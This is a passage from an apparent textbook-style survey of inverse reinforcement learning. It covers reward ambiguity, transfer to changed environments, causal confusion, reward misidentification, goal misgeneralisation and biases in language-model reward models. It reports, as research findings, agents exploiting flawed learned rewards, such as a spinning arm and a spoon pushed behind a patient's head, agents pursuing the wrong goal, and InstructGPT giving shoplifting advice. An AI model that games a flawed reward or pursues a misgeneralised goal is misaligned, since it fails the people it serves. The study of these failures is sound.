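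One can safely infer only what holds for every reward function in the class. In the corridor, all of them make going right better than waiting in both states, and the gap between the two actions in A is always nine tenths of the gap in B.

Many IRL methods return a single reward function, even when others fit the data equally well, because they restrict the form it can take. The driver with two routes home, who took the one with a left turn on 3 days out of 10, had a learned weight of −0.85 on left turns. His choices show that that route is worth 0.85 less to him than the other. The modeller assigned that loss to the turn by making left turns the only feature. A reward function that assigned it to the street before or after the turn would have fitted his choices equally well.

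## Does a learned reward still work when the environment changes?

Suppose the city rebuilds the junction where the driver with two routes home turns left, so that he now enters the next street by turning right. He should no longer mind the route if the learned loss of 0.85 applies to the left turn, but he should still avoid it if the loss applies to the street.

Changes of this kind are the main practical reason to learn a reward function. While the environment stays the same, copying the behaviour often works as well. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared an IRL method with a pure imitation method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), on simulated control tasks that did not change between training and test. With 50 demonstrations per task, GAIL scored higher on a four-legged walker (1,358.7 to 1,238.6),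 and IRL scored higher on Half-Cheetah, a running robot (1,839.8 to 1,642.8). IRL has an advantage when the learned reward function also works in a new environment. But even with a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, the learned function is guaranteed to rank policies correctly only in the training environment.

### A blocked door

Suppose that in the corridor, where the true reward is 1 for entering G, the learner has found the shaped function with a potential of 5 in B. It stores this function by state and action, as is common. The agent also has a third action, "detour", which did nothing in training and has a learned reward of 0 in A.

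Now someone blocks the door between A and B and opens a side passage. "Right" in A leaves the agent in A, and "detour" leads from A to B. Nothing changes in B.

| Action | Learned reward | Result in training | Result now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in A | 4.5 | B | A |
| Detour in A | 0 | A | B |
| Right in B | −4 | G | G |

Pushing at the blocked door earns 4.5 at every step, a discounted total of $4.5/(1-0.9) = 45$. Taking the detour and then going right earns $0 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.6$. The learner therefore pushes at the door forever. Under the true reward, pushing is worth 0 and the detour is worth 0.9.

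The 4.5 was a credit for arriving in B. In training, "right" was the only way to arrive there, so the learner could assign the credit to that action and still fit the data. If it had assigned the shaped reward to the whole transition (state, action and next state), the detour would have received the credit. Detour and right together would then earn $4.5 - 3.6 = 0.9$, and the agent would reach G. But the transition "right in A, still in A" never occurred in training, so its reward could be any number, and a high one would again keep the agent at the door.

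### How far apart equally good fits can be

Skalse and Abate prove that, under any of the three standard behavioural models, no amount of data from one environment can rule out a learned reward failing when the environment changes. Their Theorems 52 and 53 cover changes in dynamics. If the dynamics change even in a single state, some reward functions that fit the demonstrator equally well have different optimal policies in the new environment. Whatever the demonstrator does, the STARC distances between such functions, computed for the new environment, range up to the maximum of 1. Theorems 54 and 55 extend both results to a change in the discount factor, provided only that the choice of action affects where the agent goes next in at least one state.

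Skalse and Abate use an example to explain how a slight change in the environment can do so much harm. An agent is trained on a grid whose opposite edges join up and whose floor is slippery, so the action "right" moves it straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. One reward function might give 1 for each of these moves. Another might give −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal one, which also averages 1. If both functions reverse the signs for the matching leftward moves and give 0 for moving straight up or down, nobody can tell them apart by watching an agent on the slippery floor. But on a dry floor, where the agent always moves straight, the first function rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

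A much smaller change is enough, because next-state redistribution can move any amount of reward between outcomes. On the corridor's slippery floor, where "right" in B reaches G 80% of the time, a reward of −999 for reaching G and 4,000 for slipping averages 0.8, the same as the true reward. If the floor dries slightly and the agent now reaches G 81% of the time, the average becomes

$$0.81 \times (-999) + 0.19 \times 4000 = -49.19$$

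and the agent prefers to wait in B for ever. One percentage point of difference in the dynamics, multiplied by a reward in the thousands, outweighs everything the agent really cared about.

Changing the discount factor can have a similar effect. On the original, dry floor, the potential of 5,000 in B is harmless at a discount factor of 0.9. It gives rewards of 4,500 for entering B, −500 for waiting there and −4,999 for entering G. With these rewards and a discount factor of 0.91, the walk from A to G is worth $4500 - 0.91 \times 4999 \approx -49$, so the agent never leaves A. At 0.89 it walks to B and stops, because waiting there forever gives a total discounted reward of about −4,545, while entering G gives −4,999.

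These worst-case results show that bad reward functions can fit the data, but an algorithm need not return one of them. With a potential of 5 instead of 5,000, the agent would still have reached G at both discount factors. Skalse and Abate suggest that the learned function may well be close to the true one if true reward functions tend to be simple, or zero almost everywhere, and the algorithm also favours such functions. They leave the detailed analysis of that case to later work.

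### Adversarial IRL

Fu and colleagues found that learned rewards do absorb the training dynamics in practice, and they designed adversarial IRL (AIRL) to prevent it. The method trains a policy together with a discriminator, a classifier that tries to tell the expert's steps from the policy's. Training repeats four steps:

1. Let the current policy act, and record what it does.
2. Train the discriminator to separate these steps from the expert's.
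3. Turn the discriminator's output into a reward that is high for steps resembling the expert's.
4. Improve the policy on that reward.

The discriminator has a particular form:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

Here $D$ is the estimated probability that a step came from the expert, $\pi$ is the current policy and $f$ is the function to be learned. The reward in step 3 is $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$. Maximising it therefore means maximising $f$ plus an entropy bonus, as in maximum causal entropy IRL.

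When the policy finally matches the expert, the discriminator can only guess, so $D = 1/2$ everywhere. It follows that $f(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a \mid s)$, where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. Under the maximum entropy model this is the action's advantage, the amount by which its Q-value exceeds the value of the state. (GAIL's discriminator lacks the special form, and at this point it outputs 1/2 for every action and contains no reward at all.)

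An advantage fits the behaviour perfectly, but it depends on where each action led in training. With ordinary Q-values, the advantages in A are 0 for "right" and −0.09 for "detour". An agent that maximised them at the blocked door would push forever, as the agent with the shaped reward did.

To separate the goal from the dynamics, Fu and colleagues split $f$ into two learned functions:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

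The function $g$ is the reward and depends only on the state. The function $h$ is a potential meant to absorb any shaping. After training, one keeps $g$ and discards $h$.

This works because a state-only function has one number for each state. To imitate a potential of 5 in B, $g$ would have to add 4.5 in A when the agent goes right and 0 when it waits. Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled if it gives the same optimal policy as the true reward under every set of dynamics considered. They prove that $g$ is disentangled with respect to all dynamics, and equals the true reward plus a constant, under these conditions:

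- The true reward depends only on the state.
- The learned reward reproduces the expert's policy exactly in training.
- The training environment links all its states. Two states count as linked if the agent can reach both in one step from some common state, or if a chain of such links connects them.

Waiting links the states in the corridor, because the agent can reach A or B from A, and B or G from B. If the agent could only go right, no state would have two possible successors, and the proof would fail. Another theorem shows that AIRL finds the right split, with $h$ equal to the value function plus a constant, if the dynamics are also deterministic and training reaches its optimum.

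This is consistent with Skalse and Abate, whose reward functions may depend on the whole transition, because Fu and colleagues remove most of the ambiguity by assumption. Fu and colleagues also state a converse, that a reward can be disentangled for all dynamics only if it depends on the state alone. Their counterexample is a reward that depends on state and action, which fails in the same way as the reward in the blocked-door example. Taken literally, the converse is too strong, because a shaped reward that also depends on the next state has the same optimal policies as the unshaped reward under any dynamics.

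### What adversarial IRL achieved

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL in a small random environment with 16 states and 4 actions, where acting in one particular state earned a reward of 1. The state-only version of AIRL recovered this reward up to a constant. When the learned reward could also depend on actions, AIRL learned an advantage function instead. After the researchers drew new dynamics at random, planning with the state-only reward gave optimal performance, while planning with the action-dependent reward did little better than acting at random.

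In a second test, a point had to reach a target in a small maze. It had to pass the wall on the left in training and on the right in the test. State-only AIRL was the one method that consistently led new agents to the target. The action-dependent rewards encouraged them to take the old path, which was now closed. Copying the GAIL policy scored −29.9. An earlier adversarial design judges whole trajectories instead of single steps. It scored −40.2 with action-dependent rewards and −41.8 with state-only ones, so a state-only reward is not enough if training goes badly.

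In the hardest test, Fu and colleagues trained a four-legged "ant" to run forwards, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. A new agent trained on the state-only AIRL reward turned to face the direction of travel and crawled on its hind legs, a gait that appeared in none of the demonstrations. It scored 130.3, while the copied GAIL policy scored −58.8 and the earlier adversarial design scored −44.8 and −43.4. The learned reward still produced forward movement in the changed body, but the new agent scored less than half of the 315.5 achieved by an agent trained on the true reward.

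The method fails when people care about actions as well as states. If a driver dislikes turning left, a state-only function can only penalize the street he reaches after the turn, even though he doesn't mind the street itself. The function will predict his routes well until the city rebuilds the junction so that he can reach that street without turning left. The restriction to states can also lower performance when the environment stays the same. On Half-Cheetah, state-only AIRL scored 891.9, compared with 1,839.8 for the unrestricted version.

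In *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) tested AIRL on four simulated robots under changed gravity. They trained new policies on the learned reward and checked after each update whether the learned and true rewards agreed on whether the policy had improved. For state-only AIRL, the two rewards agreed between 29% and 61% of the time, depending on the robot, which is at best not much better than chance. For the action-dependent version, they agreed between 24% and 53% of the time.

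Luo and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the order of training. By the end, the discriminator has long been trained to distinguish the expert from a policy that is nearly as good, and it can no longer recognise a bad one. A new agent starts with a bad policy, so the reward is misleading from the beginning. This may also help explain why new agents did so poorly on AIRL rewards in Gleave and colleagues' maze experiment.

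Luo and colleagues' method averages discriminators saved throughout training. It also lets the reward depend on actions, but first compresses states and actions into a code from which a second network can't easily predict the next state. Agreement with the true reward rose to between 91% and 94%. The compression needs careful tuning because too little leaves traces of the dynamics in the reward, and too much removes information that the reward needs. They do not prove that the resulting reward is disentangled from the dynamics.

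### Learning from several environments

Another remedy is to watch the demonstrator under more than one set of dynamics. Consider rewards that depend on the state and action, and a demonstrator who follows the maximum causal entropy model. In an environment with dynamics $T$, the functions that fit his behaviour are exactly those of the form

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(\cdot \mid s,a)}\left[\Phi(s')\right] - \Phi(s)$$

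for some potential $\Phi$. A second environment gives a second set, with other dynamics in the formula, and the true reward lies in both.

In the original corridor, "wait" and "detour" both leave the agent in A, so shaping must add the same amount to both. With the door blocked, "wait" and "right" both leave it in A, so shaping must add the same amount to those two. A function that fits both environments therefore adds the same amount to all three actions, which is possible only if A and B have equal potentials. This rules out the potential of 5 in B and 0 in A.

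Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) note in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that earlier work had proved that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to remove the ambiguity. They ask which environments to choose when demonstrations are hard to obtain. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily change the weight of an object or the friction of a table, but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration.

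In this setting, the learner has a fixed list of environments. In each round, it picks one and receives one or more demonstrations there. It aims to find a reward function with low regret even in the worst environment on the list. The expert follows the maximum causal entropy model, and the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

The choice of environment depends on how sensitive the expert's behaviour is to each part of the reward. If a small change in some combination of weights would noticeably change what the expert does in an environment, that combination can be learned quickly from demonstrations there. More demonstrations in that environment won't help if the change has no effect on behaviour, because it amounts to shaping or affects only unreachable states. The algorithm starts by trying each environment in turn. Once its estimate is good enough to calculate these sensitivities,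 it always picks the environment that would add the most information about the combination of weights for which it has the least.

After $n$ rounds with $m$ demonstrations each, Villin and colleagues bound the worst-case regret by

$$\tilde{O}\left(\frac{d_\star\, d_U}{nm}\right)$$

Here $d_U$ is the number of independent directions of the reward that the listed environments can together reveal, and $d_\star$ is a related quantity that also reflects noise in the demonstrations. The tilde hides logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of demonstrations roughly halves the bound. The number of environments affects only the length of the opening phase. The bound requires that this phase takes up at most half of the rounds and that $m$ is not too large.

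For an environment that is not on the list, the bound has an extra term that does not shrink with more data. This term measures how strongly good behaviour in that environment depends on parts of the reward that no listed environment reveals. For example, a laboratory that varies only friction cannot learn in this way what its operator would want in a situation that changes in friction never produce.

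Villin and colleagues tested the method on sets of ten random environments, each with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave each algorithm 100 demonstrations and measured its worst regret over 1,000 new environments. Rewards transfer poorly between any two environments in a "uniform" set, while an "arbitrary" set has some similar pairs and some dissimilar ones. The table gives the regret multiplied by 100.

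| Method | Uniform set | Arbitrary set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after an opening phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| An earlier method that adapts the environment | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in a single environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloning in a single environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

On both sets, IRL in a single environment did worse than behaviour cloning, so a reward function learned from one environment did not transfer better than a policy, contrary to the usual argument. Reward functions learned from several environments did far better on the uniform set but only modestly better on the arbitrary set, where visiting each environment in turn barely beat behaviour cloning.

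Active choice helped most in a navigation task with 100 mazes, some of which had no solution. Without an opening phase, it needed 20 demonstrations to reach the same regret that visiting each maze in turn reached with 100. It often picked mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. In an open maze like this, the expert wanders at random, which lets the learner infer that all reachable squares are worth the same. But the proofs require the opening phase, and the experiments used only small environments with simulated experts who behaved exactly as the model assumes. For experts who depart from the model, Villin and colleagues prove a weaker bound, with an added error proportional to how suboptimal the experts are.

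### Planning for the new environment while learning the reward

Demonstrations often exist for only one environment, while ordinary data from the new one is plentiful. For example, an expert may have driven only on a test track, when the aim is a car that drives in the city. The obvious approach is to learn the reward on the track and then plan with it in the city. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this "modular" procedure carries an avoidable error into the new environment. A reward fitted to limited data never satisfies the equations of the training environment perfectly, and the planner optimizes for the remaining mismatch as if it were part of the goal.

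Their "coupled" method solves the equations of both environments together, so the estimate from the first can still adjust while the second is being solved. They prove that, to a first approximation, this cancels the direct effect of the mismatch. Errors from limited data on either environment's dynamics remain. With high probability, the squared error in the estimated Q-values shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the amount of data, and the regret is at most a constant times the unsquared error.

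Coupling does not resolve the ambiguity in the reward. Hao and colleagues resolve it beforehand by assuming that the reward of some reference action is known in every state. In the corridor, knowing that waiting always earns 0 would rule out all shaping, because a potential of 5 in B, for example, would change the reward for waiting there to −0.5. But the reference action's reward can't be learned from the behaviour, and if the assumed value is wrong, the learned reward is wrong too.

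They tested both procedures in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and 8 treatment combinations, using "no treatment" as the reference action. The new environment had different dynamics, a different discount factor and a different level of randomness in the policy. With 2,500 episodes of demonstrations and 25,000 episodes from the new environment, coupling reduced the squared error in estimated state values from 83.38 to 6.74, but reduced regret only from 0.171 to 0.168. At two other levels of randomness, the error fell by a similar factor and regret fell by 1% to 4%. The coupled method would give a hospital much better predictions of how patients fare, but nearly the same treatment decisions.

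A variant that started from the modular solution and learned a correction also had a regret of 0.168, but its learned reward was much further from the true one. Its squared error was 18.62, compared with 5.63 for the modular method and 4.76 for the fully coupled one. Good decisions in a new environment are therefore weak evidence that the learned reward function is correct.

### States that one demonstrator never visits

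Even correct assumptions about dynamics don't help where there is no data. A new environment may force a demonstrator through a room he never entered in training, like the one behind B's side door. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a city that closes a train line. Commuters differ in how much they care about speed, cost and crowding, and some will have to use stations where nobody has observed them, though other commuters use those stations every day.

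Their method fills the gap with data from those other people. It assumes that everyone's choices in the original environment are mixtures of a few shared patterns. The logarithm of how much more likely person $i$ is to take action $a$ in state $s$ than a reference action is

$$\Theta_{i,(s,a)} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} W_{ij}\,\phi_j(s,a)$$

where the $k$ patterns $\phi_j$ are common to everyone and the weights $W_{ij}$ belong to the person. The method first fits patterns and weights to all the recorded choices. It then works out a reward function for each pattern and adds these up with the person's weights. As in the sepsis study, an assumption about the average reward in each state removes the shaping ambiguity.

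Two commuters who weigh speed against cost in the same way at ten stations are assumed to do so at the eleventh, even if only one of them has been there. Tran and colleagues prove that each person's regret in a new environment goes to zero as the data grow, even if some people never visit some states. This requires at least that the people who do visit a state differ enough to reveal every pattern there. If only hurried commuters use a station, their choices can't show what a thrifty one would do.

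Which demonstrators visit a state matters more than how many visits it gets. Tran and colleagues deleted observations of the demonstrators who revealed most about one pattern in certain states, and compared the effect with that of deleting the same number of other observations. The errors grew with the number of targeted deletions, and the extra error was mostly in that pattern.

They also measured how well the learned rewards correlated with the true ones in states that a demonstrator had never visited but others had. With 128 demonstrators and 500 decisions from each, pooling gave correlations of 0.88 in a highway simulation, 0.53 in a navigation task with four rooms and 0.78 in a simulated recommender system whose users tire of topics. Learning from each demonstrator separately gave 0.74, 0.39 and 0.18, respectively. Pooling was also 4 to 13 times faster, because the step that needs the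 most computation runs once for each pattern instead of once for each demonstrator.

Tran and colleagues tested transfer only in the recommender system, by making it offer users less and less of their favourite genre. With either of two methods that learn from each user separately, the return fell by about 17 percentage points for every additional tenth of the time a user spent in states absent from his own data. With pooling, the return showed no clear change. All the users were simulated, and the rewards behind their choices depended on only four hidden dimensions of preference, which suits a method based on a few shared patterns. The program also uses a computational shortcut that the proof does not cover, though the shortcut made little difference in their comparisons.

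With real people, the risk is in assuming that they resemble one another. A commuter may choose like other hurried passengers at every station where she has been observed, but refuse to use another station because she was once robbed there. When the train line closes, the pooled reward function would route her through that station, and nothing in her own record could correct the mistake.

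## When does a learned reward depend on the wrong features?

The reward learned from the commuter would be wrong about a station where nobody has observed her. A learned reward can also be wrong even with plenty of data, because it depends on something that merely accompanies what the person wants.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A car's dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A neural network that learns to copy the driver from images of the dashboard and the road can predict the driver's braking almost perfectly from the light alone. It therefore learns to brake only when the light is already on, and drives badly. A network trained on the same images with the dashboard masked learns to brake for pedestrians and drives well.

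That network copied actions, but an IRL algorithm can make a similar mistake by assigning the reward to the light. Suppose the record shows a driver approaching a crossing where someone is waiting, and he brakes 9 times out of 10. The reward function has two features. The feature $b$ is 1 if he brakes, and $l$ is 1 if the light is on:

$$R = w_b\, b + w_l\, l$$

In the record $b$ always equals $l$, so the predictions depend only on the sum of the weights. Maximum entropy IRL fits the data when $w_b + w_l = \ln 9 \approx 2.20$. If both weights start at 0, they change by the same amount at every step and both end at 1.10, but other splits fit equally well. The splits lead to different behaviour only when the bulb fails:

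| Weight on braking | Weight on the light | Brakes, bulb working | Brakes, bulb broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.20 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1.10 | 1.10 | 90% | 75% |
| 0 | 2.20 | 90% | 50% |

A million more recordings from cars with working bulbs would give a more precise estimate of the sum of the two weights, but no information about how that sum is split between them. Similarly, *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reports that for robots that copy actions, such a shortcut can be an exact solution of the learning problem, "which no amount of data removes". *CIVIL* (2025) notes that the wrong weights do no harm as long as the two features also occur together when the system is in use.

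Testing on held-out recordings doesn't reveal the error either, because the light and the brake go together there too. De Haan and colleagues cite a driving simulator experiment that compared two networks, only one of which received the car's recent path as input. That network predicted held-out driving better, but had about twice as many collisions when it drove (6.49 against 3.38). An experimenter could settle the question by switching the light on or off by hand and watching whether the driver's braking changes.

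### Accurate rewards that produce bad behaviour

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) made the first systematic study of this problem for learned rewards. They define reward misidentification as learning a reward that has low error on test data but leads an agent optimising it to do poorly under the true reward. They learned rewards from comparisons between pairs of trajectories rather than from demonstrations, and modelled the person's choices as Boltzmann-rational, with a trajectory's total reward in place of the Q-value.

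The researchers used three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, an arm has to touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoon of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, a robot scratches a spot on a patient's arm. The researchers produced good and bad trajectories by adding random actions to an expert policy, then used each task's known true reward to label comparisons between them. They trained a reward network on 52,326 comparisons and trained a new agent on the learned reward. As a baseline, they trained another agent on the true reward.

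| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy of learned reward | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Learned reward, agent trained on it | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned reward, agent trained on true reward | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |
| True reward, agent trained on learned reward | −42.7 | −27.4 | −47.2 |
| True reward, agent trained on true reward | −5.6 | 128.9 | 248.4 |
| Success, agent trained on learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
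| Success, agent trained on true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |

In every task, the learned reward was higher for the bad agent than for the good one. The agents had found behaviour that scored very highly under the learned reward, so their training was not at fault.

The Reacher arm folded up and spun at high speed. In the training data, fast rotation had occurred slightly more often with high reward, and the network had given it a small positive weight. When the arm spun fast enough, even that small weight produced a large total reward. The feeding robot pushed the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind the head.

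More comparisons of the same kind raised the test accuracy but didn't reliably improve the behaviour. When the number of comparisons increased from 780 to 52,326, success rose from 6% to 60% in Feeding, but only from 4% to 10% in Reacher and from 0% to 1% in Itch Scratching. In Reacher, the true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7. On a fourth task, the running robot Half-Cheetah, the larger datasets produced a roughly correct reward. Tien and colleagues think this happened because the true reward is simple. It depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network received directly as an input.

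They then varied the conditions one at a time.

**Distractor features.** The true reward in Reacher depends on the distance to the target and the force applied, but the network also received joint angles and rotation speeds. Performance improved almost linearly as the researchers removed these extra inputs. In Feeding, removing irrelevant inputs didn't help, because the problem came from a relevant input, the spoon's position relative to the mouth.

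**Noisy preferences.** Simulated users made Boltzmann-style errors, gave too little weight to early parts of a trajectory, reversed 10% of their answers at random, or skipped pairs in which both attempts were bad. The learned rewards still had high test accuracy, but the behaviour they produced was much worse. Users who skipped bad pairs never gave a wrong answer, yet the reward learned from their answers led to far worse behaviour than one learned from complete answers, even though its test accuracy was at least as high.

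**Partial observation.** When the reward network's input left out the food's position, success in the Feeding task fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. An agent trained on the true reward with the same restricted input succeeded 99% of the time, so the food's position was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task.

Reward learning failed on the Itch Scratching task even with full information, error-free preferences and no distractors. Performance improved greatly only when the researchers added an input that directly indicated whether the robot had just scratched the spot. People seldom know in advance which input of this kind a network will need.

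### How optimisation leads away from the data

A simplified version of the feeding task shows how a learned reward can pass every test and still fail. Let $x$ be the spoon's position in centimetres, with 0 at the mouth and negative numbers in front of it. The true reward is $-|x|$, the negative of the distance to the mouth, and the learned reward is $x$. If the spoon stays in front of the face in all the training data, the two functions are identical on that data, so the learned reward predicts every comparison correctly.

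But an agent that maximises $x$ doesn't stop at the mouth. When the spoon is 20 cm behind the mouth, the learned reward is 20 and the true reward is −20. The agent leaves the region covered by the data because the learned reward is higher outside it, not because someone changed the environment, as happened with the blocked door. Test accuracy is an average over recorded situations, but the agent searches for the situation with the highest learned reward, which may well be one where that reward is too high.

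Tien and colleagues measured this shift by estimating the KL divergence between the states in the reward's training data and those that the new agent visited. This divergence is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ. In Feeding, it was 4.7 when the reward network's inputs included information about the food and 45.7 when they did not. They also computed EPIC distances to the true reward. A reward learned from noisy preferences was closer to the true reward than one learned from error-free preferences on the training data (0.136 against 0.165), but farther from it on the states that agents visited during optimisation (0.164 against 0.130).

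Tien and colleagues tried penalising the agent for straying from the data, using a second network to estimate how unfamiliar each state was. The agent did even worse, apparently because it could exploit that network's errors too. They also tried to supply the missing data by asking for new comparisons during training, adding ten trajectories from the latest policy in each of 50 rounds. In their preliminary test, the rewards still had a low test error and still produced poor behaviour.

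A biased reward can do more harm in a more capable agent. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment and a learned reward. A better environment model normally reduces mistakes, but if the reward is biased, it helps the agent plan more competently for the wrong goal. If a feeding robot's reward wrongly favours holding the spoon behind the patient's head, a more capable robot is more likely to get it there.

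### Data that separates the features

If an irrelevant feature nearly always occurs with a relevant one, the rare exceptions are the most valuable data. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built a method for finding these exceptions in a fixed collection of recorded attempts. They tested it on six small grid tasks designed to mislead the learner. In one, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal square. The water ripples when the agent moves and calms when it stops, so in recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal, calm water indicates success. A learner can mistake calm water for the goal, and an agent trained on the resulting reward may stop anywhere. In another task, the agent has to pick up a key, and most keys in training are yellow.

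Their method, IMPEC, ranks the attempts instead of comparing random pairs:

1. Choose the attempt whose rank would most reduce the reward network's uncertainty.
2. Ask the person to compare it with attempts already in the ranking until its place is clear.
3. Use that place to infer how it compares with all the others.

With 100 attempts already in the ranking, placing a new one takes about seven questions and gives 100 comparisons. With the same number of questions, IMPEC had a higher average return than standard preference learning in the simplest water task (18.1 versus 12.9) and in a version with lava (17.7 versus 8.7). The gain was small when the agent had to fetch a key (11.5 versus 10.6), and every method did badly when it had to find a particular door. The averages mainly reflect how many of the five runs per task ended with the wrong goal, and Chen and colleagues describe the statistical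 evidence as not particularly strong. The simulated people also made few mistakes, and one wrong answer can misplace an attempt relative to many others.

IMPEC can't help if the recordings contain no exceptions, but a person can supply the missing information in another form. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that sees only large red boxes and small blue ones. A person who always prefers the red box may care about size or colour. If she adds "because it picks up the large box", it is clear that she cares about size. The method converts this reason into a direction in the network's representation of trajectories, then trains the network so that differences along that direction account for the preference. When test conditions differed from training, it predicted preferences up to 1.5 times as accurately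 as the comparison methods.

Another way is to let the person rearrange the scene. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) tested this with a robot arm that had to avoid passing over a laptop with a harmless cup beside it. Pulling the arm away from the laptop also pulled it away from the cup, and none of the models they tested learned from these corrections that only the laptop mattered. When they replayed the same arm movement and moved the laptop instead, one model learned roughly the right reward. The others either marked too wide an area or missed the laptop. The researchers made these corrections themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether ordinary users would choose such informative ones.

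*Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) points out that IRL from demonstrations usually pools all the demonstrations into one dataset, which can hide the fact that a correlation holds in one group but not in another. This loss of information is easy to avoid. For example, if half of the drivers had cars with a broken bulb, an algorithm that kept the two groups apart could look for a reward that explains both groups' driving.

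### A correct reward and the wrong goal

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a reward that was correct throughout training. The best-known demonstration is *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), which used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The agent is rewarded only for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the test levels, the researchers put it in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

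Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation. In an ordinary failure to generalise, the agent would instead get stuck or fall into a pit.

Their agent was rewarded for getting the coin. It consisted of a policy and a critic, a network that estimates how much reward will follow from each state. On 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no significant difference. The researchers then made the end wall passable. The critic had learned to value the wall, and its estimate was highest just before it. But the policy had learned to go right, and the agent went through the wall all 114 times it got there.

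An observer who applied IRL to this agent in the training levels could not have told whether its goal was to reach the coin or to go right, because both goals produce the same behaviour there. Langosco and colleagues compare the problem to Amin and Singh's experimental ambiguity. As in Amin and Singh's maze with movable walls, a different environment separates the explanations. Training in different environments can also help prevent the problem. When the coin was placed randomly in only 2% of training levels, the agent went for it far more often.

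In CoinRun the researchers changed the environment, but an agent can also cause the change itself. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. The agent could also pick up shields, each of which destroyed one monster. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for nearly all of that time, so collecting shields was a good strategy. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting useless shields when it could have been collecting apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem.

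An arm that spins instead of reaching and a character that runs past the coin are different kinds of failure, though they look alike from the outside. Langosco and colleagues give a test that distinguishes them by scoring the bad behaviour with the reward function used in training. A high score means the reward is wrong and the agent is following it, while a low score despite competent behaviour means the agent has learned a different goal.

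| Bad behaviour | Its score under the training reward | Score of good behaviour | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher arm spins | 45.0 | 3.4 | The learned reward |
| CoinRun agent misses the coin | 0 | 10 | The policy's goal |
| Half-Cheetah runs too slowly | 191 | 816 | The training of the policy |

The Half-Cheetah numbers are from Tien and colleagues' largest dataset. In that case, the learned reward correctly favoured the better runner, but the new agent had not learned to run well. To rule out failures caused by lack of ability, Shah and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation only if the agent is capable of the intended task in the new situation, for example if it succeeds after a little extra training.

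The test requires knowing how the training reward would have scored the behaviour, which is often unclear for language models. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that gave detailed advice on shoplifting, although it was trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. Perhaps its training contained few harmful questions, and it had learned to be informative whatever the question. But OpenAI had told the raters who compared answers during training to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the shoplifting advice, in which case the reward was wrong. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the raters had disagreed, and Shah and colleagues do not decide between the explanations.

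### Reward models for language models

Developers commonly train language models against a reward model, a neural network that scores answers and usually learns from people's comparisons of answers. People may have preferred longer, more confident or more flattering answers in many of these comparisons, so the network can pick up those features, just as the Reacher reward picked up rotation speed.

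*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured dependence on the wrong features in five openly available reward models, including one then at the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. To test for length bias, the researchers gave each school mathematics problem a short correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length (both averaged under 200 words) and a wordy correct answer (477 words on average). A reward model that ignored length would rank the short and the long correct answers above the incorrect one equally often. The oldest model ranked the long correct answer above the incorrect one far more often than it did the short one, for which it did no better than chance. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove the bias towards length, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.

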